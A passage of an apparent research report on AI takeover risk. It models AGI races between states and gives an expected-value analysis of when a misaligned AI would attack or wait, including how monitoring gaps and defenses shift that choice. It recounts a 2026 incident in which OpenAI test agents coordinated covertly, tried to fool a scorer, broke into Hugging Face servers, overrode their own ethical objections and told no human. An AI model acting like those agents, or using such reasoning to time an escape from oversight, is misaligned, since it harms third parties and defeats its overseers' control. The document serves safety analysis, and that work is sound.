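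Safety research takes time, so π depends on how long the states wait before deploying: π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the length of the wait and λ is the rate of progress in safety research. A state that deploys at once is almost certain to fail, and each extra year of research raises π by less than the one before. If λ is 0.2 per year, π reaches 0.8 after about eight years.

The leader's expected payoff is L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower's is F = SπV − (1 − π)D. The follower spends nothing on the project but faces the same expected loss, (1 − π)D.

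A state would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F. Because the expected loss appears in both formulas, it cancels out when you subtract one from the other. As long as S is below one half, what remains is

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

D has dropped out, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the choice. A state with no rival would decide differently. It would deploy only if L were above zero, which requires

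V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

This second threshold rises with D. When V lies between the two thresholds, a state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

### The model with numbers

Suppose that π is 0.8, the project costs 10 (in trillions of dollars), AGI is worth 25, and the winner takes all. A disaster, which has a probability of 0.2, would cost each state 100. The leader then expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −10, while the follower expects −20. Both would lose, but the leader would lose 10 less. A state with no rival would wait until AGI was worth 37.5, whereas two rivals would deploy once it was worth 12.5.

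If the ten-day attack convinces both states that a disaster would be twice as bad, D rises to 200. The leader then expects a payoff of −30 and the follower −40, so leading is still better by 10. A state with no rival would now wait until AGI was worth 62.5, but the threshold for rivals stays at 12.5.

The attack could even hasten deployment if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of building an aligned AGI and its rival has a 60% chance, then each sees a 40% chance of disaster if the rival builds AGI first, compared with 20% if it does so itself. That difference matters more the worse the disaster would be.

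| What each state believes | D | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally safe | 100 | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| Both are equally safe | 200 | −30 | −40 | 10 |
| The rival is less safe | 100 | −10 | −40 | 30 |
| The rival is less safe | 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 |

Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Even with D at 100, a state with these beliefs would rather deploy an AGI worth nothing than leave deployment to its rival. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified moving fast partly by the need to stop less careful or less trustworthy developers from reaching AGI first.

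However, a failed takeover attempt would probably teach people more about how likely a disaster is than about how bad it would be, and π does not cancel out. If both states lowered π from 0.8 to 0.3, leading would yield −72.5 and following −70, so each would prefer to hold back. In this example, they would switch when π fell to 0.4, the cost of the project divided by the value of AGI. People who expect AGI to be worth far more than it costs would need to be much more pessimistic before they held back. If it were worth 1,000, they would keep racing until π fell to 1%.

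The attack might also raise V, by showing governments how much they could do with an equally capable AI that obeyed them.

### Whether the rival would really go ahead

The comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that both states wait. In the example, the payoff if both wait is zero, which is better than −10 or −20. A state that deployed while its rival waited would create the danger itself, so D would matter again.

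Mutual waiting is fragile, though, because V, the value of AGI, can rise. If V might one day exceed 37.5, each state's rival would then have a good reason to deploy, so each state would do better to deploy slightly earlier. The rival can reason the same way and would want to deploy earlier still. Repeating this reasoning makes deployment earlier and earlier, until it happens when V is only 12.5. To hold back, each state needs some assurance that the other will keep holding back too.

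*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which each country's outcome depends partly on its rival's choice. Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate at the expense of safety. The first to succeed gets a benefit A, the second gets a smaller benefit B, and both lose c if either accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival still has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first.

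If one country accelerates, both bear c whatever the other does, so c cancels out of the other's decision, just as D does. Against a cautious rival, accelerating is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 16 before subtracting c. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose a failed takeover attempt raises their estimate of c to 30. Each country would then prefer to be cautious if it could count on the other to do the same. But accelerating would still be the best reply to a rival that accelerates, so the failed attempt would make an agreement possible but would not be enough to produce one.

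Several other writers also think the main obstacle is trust. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power, and expects states to put survival first, should conclude that racing is self-defeating. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates that a mutual pause becomes stable when the probability of doom reaches 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, or 10% if doom is nine times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

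Under some assumptions, a state might pause even while its rival raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and assumes that a state which pauses for safety might still win. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and technological uncertainty is fairly low, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state would do better to pause whatever its rival did. The severity of a catastrophe still affects the choice when the rival races, because the pausing state has about an 18% chance of winning, and would then win safely. That chance seems too high, since a state that had really stopped developing superintelligence would be unlikely to finish first.

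Roussel and colleagues also describe how a state that is well ahead may pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up. This seems quite plausible after a failed takeover attempt. The country whose company lost control of its AI might stop out of alarm and then find its lead shrinking.

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker, but a president facing an election might care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest. One commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that leaders might also hope AI will let them live far longer, which would give them a personal reason to hurry.

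### Whether the winner takes all and everyone shares the loss

In the numerical example, neither state would want to lead if the follower could expect more than a quarter of the gains. The incentive to lead therefore depends heavily on whether the first state to build AGI would dominate the others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that it could, partly because it would have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, and that depends on several demanding technical conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite arguments that spying could make any lead short-lived.

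But the race could continue if governments mistakenly believed that total victory was possible. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because the penalties for breaking it, even if they look large today, might seem trivial to a country that had become much more powerful. Its leaders or their intentions might also have changed. The promise might still help if rivals were unsure that domination was possible, since it would only have to make them somewhat less afraid.

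The assumption of equal losses fits human extinction better than a disaster people survive. The ten-day attack might do most of its damage in the country that hosted the cloud provider, and victims might sue the company. If the leader would lose 100 in a disaster and the follower only 40, leading would yield −10 and following −8, so the leader would hold back. But a state that expected most of the harm to fall elsewhere would have even less reason to wait. Tan leaves unequal losses to future research.

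### When a shock would change the outcome

Tan writes in the abstract that warning shots will fail to deter the race, but accepts in the paper that a severe enough shock could. It would have to make governments impose liability on whoever deploys an unsafe AGI, or make rivals share the gains.

Liability works because only the leader pays it. In the numerical example, a penalty of more than 50, payable if the AGI turned out to be misaligned, would make it better to follow than to lead. The penalty would have to be 200, twice each state's loss, for deployment to happen only when it benefited the two states together, because the disaster would harm both. Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the losses from global ruin, and thinks liability is more useful for disasters that people survive.

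A developer would have to deposit the money in advance, because there may be nobody left to collect it afterward. In the paper, the developer would forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This rule is stricter than the one in the equations, where the leader pays only if the AGI is misaligned. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of a little more than 10 would be enough in the example.

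Sharing the gains reduces the advantage of coming first. With an equal split, paying to lead would not be worthwhile, however valuable AGI was. A *windfall clause*, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI, could bring the split closer to equal. But sharing agreements and deposits both need someone to enforce them, and no regulator has authority over the United States and China. A state might also decide that dominance is worth losing its deposit.

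Inspections would help at first, because a state that could see its rival was years from AGI would know it had time for safety work. Near the end of the race they could do harm, because a state that saw its rival about to reach AGI might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with shared gains.

The exception also makes the argument easier to test. In the model, fear alone can't cause a long slowdown. The model would be wrong if rival developers slowed down for years after a failed attempt without any change in who bore the losses from disasters, who gained from success or what the rivals could verify about each other.

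### Defensive AI and the blame for the attack

Suppose the technicians who stopped the ten-day attack reported that they had been too slow and that AI tools had found most of the captured machines. Officials might decide that the next rogue AI would be more capable, and that only an equally capable AI could keep up with it. By that reasoning, a government that paused would leave its hospitals and power grids with outdated protection. Hugging Face's turn to Chinese models suggests how quickly people under attack would want AI's help.

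The argument has force because better defenses could reduce the harm from a disaster even if nobody slowed down. In the numerical example, defenses that cut D from 100 to 25 would turn the leader's expected loss of 10 into an expected gain of 5. But the argument supports building defenses much more than racing toward AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes strengthening resilience and countering hostile uses of AI, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Some tools that defend a network can also help attack one, and Abraham and colleagues note that arms races are especially likely when rivals can't tell offensive and defensive abilities apart. A program meant to prevent another ten-day attack could therefore look to a rival like preparation for a cyberwar.

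The race could also speed up if each state blamed the other's carelessness. If the AI came from an American company, Chinese officials might see the attack as the US government's failure, or even as its weapon. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reaction to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, which found that they treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. American officials might answer that the incident showed why authoritarian governments must never control such systems. Each side would then have a reason to trust itself more than its rival, which is the condition for the saviour premium.

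The country responsible might instead lose confidence in its own developers. If it now estimated its own chance of building an aligned AGI at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.8, leading would be worse than following by 15. This loss of confidence would slow that country down, although its rival might become more confident and speed up.

If an AI failed on purpose, as Bostrom described, the failure could also speed up development by giving people false confidence in whatever seemed to have stopped the AI.

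### The comparison with nuclear and biological weapons

Critics of this view can point out that rival states have limited dangerous weapons before. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of adversaries accepting limits because they recognized a shared danger. Patell and Guest write that at some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. The comparison shows only that enemies can agree to limits without trusting each other's motives, if each expects to be worse off without them.

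The analogy with nuclear deterrence fails partly because nobody can punish a state for deploying AGI in the way a nuclear power can retaliate against an attack. If both sides can strike back, a state that starts a nuclear war brings destruction on itself, while one that holds back can hope to preserve the peace. Tan finds that D stays in the calculation in this case, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. A misaligned AGI might harm the state that deployed it, but that wouldn't deter a state that thought its own system was safe.

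Nuclear rivalry also did not stop the superpowers from building the bomb. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats building nuclear weapons as a true prisoner's dilemma, and using them against an enemy that can retaliate as a problem of trust. Building AGI or first switching it on might itself cause the disaster, so an agreement that governed only its use could come too late. The essay suggests a closer parallel from the Manhattan Project, when some people feared that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Calculations before the first test showed that the chance was small. If it had been large, every country would have had a reason not to build the bomb, provided it could count on the others not to build one either.

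Checking compliance would be harder as well. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current methods of measuring its abilities are unreliable. Without good monitoring, a state could not tell whether its rival had broken an agreement, and a threat to resume racing in response would mean little.

In a version of the model where countries choose again each round, Abraham and colleagues find that cautious development is easier to sustain when it brings large benefits in the meantime. If the gain from accelerating is still greater than the expected harm from the shared risk, cooperation gets harder as AGI approaches, because there is less time left to enjoy the benefits of caution. Cooperation gets easier as AGI approaches if the expected harm exceeds the gain. A failed takeover attempt might well convince governments that AGI was near, but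 whether that helped or hurt cooperation would depend on how much the attempt had also raised their estimate of the danger.

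## Whether a misaligned AI would strike before it is strong enough

An AI that wants lasting power will probably lose if it attacks early, but if it waits, its developers may retrain or replace it before a better chance comes. People who think failed attempts will be rare expect such an AI to wait, but titotal's argument about rash AIs requires only one AI to attack early.

### The choice as a calculation

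Suppose that taking over is worth 1 to the AI, and that failure and quiet replacement are both worth 0. Let p0 be its chance of success if it attacks now, p1 its chance if it attacks later, and q the probability that it survives until then with its goals unaltered. Attacking now is worth p0 and waiting is worth q × p1, so the AI does better to attack now if

p0 > q × p1.

If p0 is 5% and p1 is 60%, the AI should attack now only if q is below about 8% (5 divided by 60). Even a 10% chance of lasting until the better moment would justify waiting. For the AI that Kokotajlo imagined, which attacks with a 1% chance of success, q would have to be below about 1.7% if p1 is still 60%.

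Now suppose that q is 5%. Attacking is worth 0.05 and waiting is worth 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03, so the AI should attack. But if failure is even slightly worse for the AI than replacement, say −0.05 instead of 0, it should wait. An immediate attack fails 95% of the time, so its value drops to 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The value of waiting barely changes, at 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.05), or 0.029, because the AI will probably never get to attack. The same is true for any value of failure below about −0.02.

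A lot therefore depends on whether a failed attack would set back the AI's goals more than quiet replacement would, and it probably would. A company that routinely replaces a model may train the next one by similar methods, and some of the old goals may carry over. After an attack, the company would try to find and remove those goals. But an AI that expected a hidden copy of itself to survive the attack might prefer failure to replacement, which would give it more reason to attack early.

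The inequality shows which choice has the higher expected value, given the AI's own estimates. Nobody has observed an AI making this calculation about taking power, and a real one might not think in expected values. It would also have options between attacking and doing nothing, such as preparing quietly, which would raise p1 but could get it caught.

### What makes waiting more or less attractive

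Frequent retraining is the most obvious reason for an early attack. Suppose each new generation of a model has a 50% chance of keeping the AI's goals, with p0 at 5% and p1 at 60%. If the better chance is three generations away, q is 12.5% and the AI should wait. If it is four generations away, q is about 6% and the AI should attack now. But if each generation has an 80% chance of keeping the goals, the AI should wait up to eleven generations. The choice therefore depends on how well goals survive retraining, which researchers know little about.

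Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* is about models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The plan makes sense only if the model has goals that reach beyond the current training episode, if behaving well stops training from changing those goals, and if the chance of power later is good enough. A model without long-term goals has little reason to want lasting power. A model that has long-term goals but expects to lose them in training whatever it does is more likely to make a premature attempt.

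Rival AIs can also make waiting less attractive. A rival with different goals might take over first, or it might fail and cause a crackdown on all the others. But rivals could give an AI a reason to wait if it expected their attack to keep the defenders busy.

Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment plans, along with power grids and supply chains that can survive containment, would deter hostile AIs by making them less sure of success. The arithmetic supports this only if failure is worse for the AI than replacement. If better defenses halve both p0 and p1, to 2.5% and 30%, their ratio stays the same. An AI for which failure is no worse than replacement would then attack in the same circumstances as before, although it would fail more often. If failure is worth −0.05, an attack with a 2.5% chance of success is worse than replacement, and the AI should not attack now under any circumstances.

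An AI that expects defenses to improve also has a reason to attack before they do. If it has a 5% chance of success now and expects better defenses to limit its later chance to 10%, it should attack now unless it is at least 50% likely to survive until then. A slow, public program to harden infrastructure could therefore prompt an early attack, though most of this danger again disappears if failing would leave the AI worse off than not attacking.

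| Situation | p0 | p1 | Attack now if q is below (failure worth 0) | Attack now if q is below (failure worth −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Very weak AI | 1% | 60% | 1.7% | never |
| Defenses halve both chances | 2.5% | 30% | 8% | never |
| Defenses will improve later | 5% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| AI overrates its present chance | 30% | 60% | 50% | 46% |

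The case in the last row is the hardest to do anything about, because an AI acts on what it believes its chances are. If it believes it has a 30% chance when the true figure is 5%, a modest penalty for failure hardly affects its decision. Titotal's argument suggests that uneven abilities make such a mistake more likely. General optimism is less of a problem. An AI that doubles its estimates of both p0 and p1 leaves their ratio unchanged, so if failure carries no penalty, it will make the same choice. Premature attacks come from AIs that overrate their present chances relative to their later ones.

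Impatience has a similar effect. If an AI values later success half as much as success now, the threshold for q in the starting example doubles to about 17%. At the extreme, an AI that cares only about its current task gains nothing by waiting. It also has no use for lasting power, but it might still do something drastic before its time runs out.

### Offering the AI something better

So far, an AI that doesn't attack gets nothing unless it survives to attack later. People could change that by offering misaligned AIs some kind of payment for revealing their aims and working for humans, as Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) propose in *Making deals with early schemers*.

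Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of succeeding if it attacks now and a 5% chance of lasting until later. A company offers it something it values at 0.1, where a successful takeover is worth 1, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that the company will keep its word. The offer is then worth 0.07, more than attacking now (0.05) or waiting (0.03). If the AI had a 50% chance of lasting until later, waiting would be worth 0.3 and the same offer would be far too small. Deals like this would therefore appeal most to the AIs that are otherwise most likely to attack early.

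The 70% is probably too high. Developers routinely test models with made-up situations, so a model could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test, and it could not take the company to court for breaking a promise. The value of 0.1 may also be too high. An AI whose goals could use up most of the world's resources might see very little value in a modest payment, whereas one whose goals require few resources might accept readily. Developers could find out which kind of AI they have by making the offer, and they would lose little by doing so, provided that models don't learn to fake misalignment to get paid.

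### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing to an observation of this choice. It wasn't a takeover attempt, but hundreds of agents had to decide whether to take a risky and forbidden action, and most of their written reasoning survives.

On July 7, OpenAI restarted a series of tests with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

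The agents were supposed to work alone. On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help on an internal service that all of them could reach. Others found it and replied. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

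Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. They spent the next several days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had never installed. Some of them thought that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer, and early on July 11 one found a way into part of its systems. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined in.

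About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, most of them quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not find out why, so nobody knows how far the attack would have gone otherwise. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

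Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model had powered the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether any of its data was affected. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only because agents had meanwhile broken into its research systems, which set off an alert on July 19. Investigators connected the two break-ins on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

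Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, another alert led staff to a message board that agents were using during an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. After a more serious break-in came to light on July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, but new agents built another within days.

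For an AI deciding when to attack, slow detection raises p0. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That claim is probably a little generous, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack. But the bigger problem was that nobody had switched on a monitor for these tests, and an AI waiting for a good moment to attack would look for such gaps.

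### How the agents weighed their risks

The agents' reasoning sometimes resembled the strike-or-wait calculation, although they stood to lose only a test score. Several of their projects needed a volunteer to try something that would probably ruin its own run. Organizers looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budget, or that had already seen their flag and so believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run early for an experiment. It gave in after deciding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

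Another agent, which still had something to lose, deleted an experiment of its own shortly before submitting its task. It estimated that the experiment had perhaps a 20% chance or more of spoiling its result and would help in fewer than 5% of cases. These are single cases from a huge set of records, but they show agents taking bigger risks when they thought they had no future, without anyone telling them to.

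The volunteers also took risks to benefit other agents, which the inequality does not account for. Wijk and colleagues found that agents shared discoveries freely and did not seem to leave the work to others. If copies of a power-seeking AI behaved like this, losing a single copy would hardly matter to them, so some might try small attacks long before the group was ready for a large one. Those attacks would harm the group only if people traced them back to it.

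The agents were also often wrong. Besides worrying about a check that didn't exist, they tried to predict when their machines would crash and restart, saw patterns in very little data, and warned each other about waves of restarts that never came. Some appear to have disabled themselves in risky experiments. This fits titotal's picture of capable AIs with poor judgment, although better models may make fewer such mistakes.

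titotal's simulation treats each AI's decision as separate, but these agents influenced each other a great deal. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one took this as permission and carried on. In a separate case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. In a group like this, the most eager member can set the date for everybody.

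Objections sometimes worked. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. A few agents refused to take any part in the attack. But none of them told a human, and in about 1,300 records the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent even considering it.

### What the agents wanted

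In records that METR and Redwood examined, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was out of bounds but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. These records contradict Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, in July, that the models might not have thought of what they were doing as cheating.

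Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts. Most wanted both, but the main motive was understanding the scorer in about 60% of cases and finding solutions or records in about 30%. They conclude that the agents attacked mostly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

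These figures are uncertain because the investigators had far too much material to read themselves. They used AI agents to classify it and did not have time to check the results closely. The AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

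Still, nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents wanted lasting power. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in getting hold of shared infrastructure or login credentials. This is a kind of power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, but they apparently wanted these things to help with a test that would soon be over. They also worked hard on ways to falsify their own records, again to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

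The attack is therefore good evidence that AI agents can start a large, coordinated and reckless operation even with no prospect of keeping what they gain. But these agents had limited budgets and a task to finish, so they had no later opportunity to wait for. An AI with long-term goals would have more to lose by exposing itself, and might not have attacked in the same situation.

The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the agents ran without the instructions and safety checks that OpenAI's public products have. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

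One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could be right if more capable models give fewer warnings, as Carlsmith expects. But if later models remain as focused on their immediate tasks as these agents were, there should be many more incidents.

### Other incidents in 2026

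The July attack on Hugging Face was the largest of several similar events. On May 12, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. By the end of the month, agents were using such notes to share ways of getting onto the internet. On May 26, in an unrelated project, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and used them to create material on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this incident and the July attack. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too.

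In every case OpenAI describes in detail, the agents began by trying to complete an assigned task. This suggests that the behavior comes from something in how developers train agents to persist and cooperate, rather than from a single strange model. OpenAI's review found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

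That finding matters for q. When OpenAI wiped the first message board in early July, it removed the messages but not the model's tendency to write them, because it had trained the model while that board was in use. If an unwanted goal were as durable as this habit, an AI could expect the goal to survive some changes to its surroundings, and perhaps some retraining, which would give it a reason to wait.

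A second incident, on July 19, supports the same conclusion. Agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's Astra, found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the company's research systems. No one has found a common plan between the two groups. But if one model can continue another's work, an AI might expect some of its own work to outlast it, and it would lose less by being replaced than the simple calculation assumes. The company locked away the first model's weights within days and later paused some of its training.

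## How much damage a failed attempt could do

By definition, a failed attempt can do no more damage than human institutions can survive. An attempt that a laboratory stops within an hour might do almost none.

### How high the upper bound is

An AI takeover attempt could fail and still kill a large share of humanity, because states can survive enormous losses. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and the same government was in power at the end. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in much of Europe, and the English and French monarchies survived. Losing one in seven people worldwide today would mean more than a billion deaths.

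Modern governments may be more fragile than those of the 1940s, because they depend on electricity and computer networks. Gruetzemacher warns that if digital infrastructure failed for only a few days, supply chains could break down on an unprecedented scale. A state might then collapse after far fewer deaths than the Soviet Union suffered. But the takeover attempt would still have failed if institutions in other countries stayed in charge.

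Extinction lies above this bound. In 2025, a team at the research organization RAND studied whether an AI could cause it, and the team's leader, Michael Vermeer, summarizes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team found that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly producing a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases.

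According to Vermeer, an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without humans. This is some comfort about extinction, but it is little help in estimating the damage from a failed attempt, because Vermeer's team deliberately considered only complete extinction. An AI with three of the four could still kill billions of people. Such a disaster might also destroy every government, in which case it would be too severe for this report to count as a failed attempt, even if humanity survived.

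### Attacks on companies, power grids and payments

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a small Ukrainian software company to some of the world's largest businesses. Fortune (2018) reported that the UK and US governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and that the White House called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack ever. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers. The drug maker Merck had to stop production and borrow HPV vaccines from a US government stockpile. FedEx expected to need about three months to fully restore its systems, according to Security Affairs.

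The White House put the total damage at $10 billion, but much of that is guesswork. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* cites the security company Cybereason's count of $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by late 2017, while noting that the real figure was probably much higher. Later estimates for six of the biggest victims add up to about $2.3 billion. The rest of the $10 billion would have to come from thousands of smaller losses, or from companies that didn't publish their losses.

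An accident in July 2024 did damage on a similar scale. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, about $5.4 billion.

NotPetya spread automatically and the CrowdStrike update was a mistake, so neither could respond to the people trying to repair the damage. A hostile AI could find and destroy backups, or break into a computer again after technicians had repaired it. Both figures are therefore probably too low for an AI that took over as many machines and tried to keep them.

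Attacks on power grids have so far done limited damage. In 2015, attackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but only for a few hours. A year later, attackers, possibly the same group, took a substation near Kyiv offline. They seem to have intended lasting damage, but the outage was brief.

The insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modeled a much worse attack in *Business Blackout* (2015). In their scenario, hackers damage generators in the northeastern United States, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power, some for weeks. Lloyd's expected water pumps to stop, ports to close, and deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed. The attack costs the US economy $243 billion, or $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Times' *New report predicts effects of hackers shutting down the US power grid*. The Cambridge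 Centre for Risk Studies describes the attack as improbable but technically possible.

The outage in the Lloyd's scenario lasts weeks, rather than the few hours seen in Ukraine, mostly because equipment is physically damaged. If attackers only open switches, staff can close them again, by hand if necessary. Replacing a wrecked generator takes much longer. To cause a long outage, an attacker has to break equipment or keep the staff out. Carlsmith notes that an AI would find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human labor, so long outages will become easier to cause if grid operators replace their staff with machines.

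A later study by the same partners estimated a larger loss from an attack on a major payment system. Lloyd's put it at $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years, the average of three levels of severity that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Weighting the loss by its probability gives $140 billion, which implies about a 4% chance of any such attack. Lloyd's rated the $16 trillion version a one-in-1,000-year event.

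No observed cyberattack has caused losses close to these, so the estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how a shock spreads through the world economy. The damage is limited mainly because an attack on payments leaves farms, factories and workers intact. Trade can restart if banks can reconstruct who owned what and central banks lend freely in the meantime. In the scenario, Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year.

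### Engineered disease

A disease could kill far more people than a blackout. Estimates of the deaths COVID-19 caused, directly or indirectly, range from about 15 million to 35 million. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, much of which is a money value placed on death and illness. Lloyd's modeled a pandemic using lost economic output instead and estimated a worldwide loss of $13.6 trillion, almost four times its average for the payments attack.

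An engineered disease could do more damage than COVID-19, which killed only a small percentage of the people it infected. An AI could look for something deadlier, and RAND's team thought someone could probably design far worse pathogens.

An AI trying to kill people with a disease would face several obstacles. It would need laboratories and materials, and until robots can do the work, it would need people, who may notice what they are making. A very deadly disease would also frighten people into staying away from each other, which would slow its spread. And an AI that relies on human workers to run its power stations would harm itself by killing them, though this wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't understand its dependence on them or is desperate enough not to care.

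### War and manipulation

An AI might start a war between states to distract them, or start one by accident while trying to seize weapons. It could provoke fighting by breaking into military computers or by making one government believe that another had attacked it. The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million people in six years, though only two nuclear weapons were used in it.

Government leaders still have to decide to fight, and most of them badly want to avoid a nuclear war. According to a RAND newsletter, an article by RAND researchers identifies six ways AI could cause the next big war but concludes that it probably won't. A war would also threaten the data centers and power supplies that the AI needs. But Carlsmith points out that deterrence may work poorly against an AI. An AI may have no "return address" for a state to threaten with retaliation, and it might have hidden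 copies of itself elsewhere.

The damage from manipulation is harder to estimate because most of it comes through what the manipulated people do, such as a worker opening a locked door or a general acting on a forged message. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, deception and blackmail among the ways an AI could get people to work for it. Manipulation alone did measurable damage in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US stocks lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, then recovered almost as fast once the news agency denied the story.

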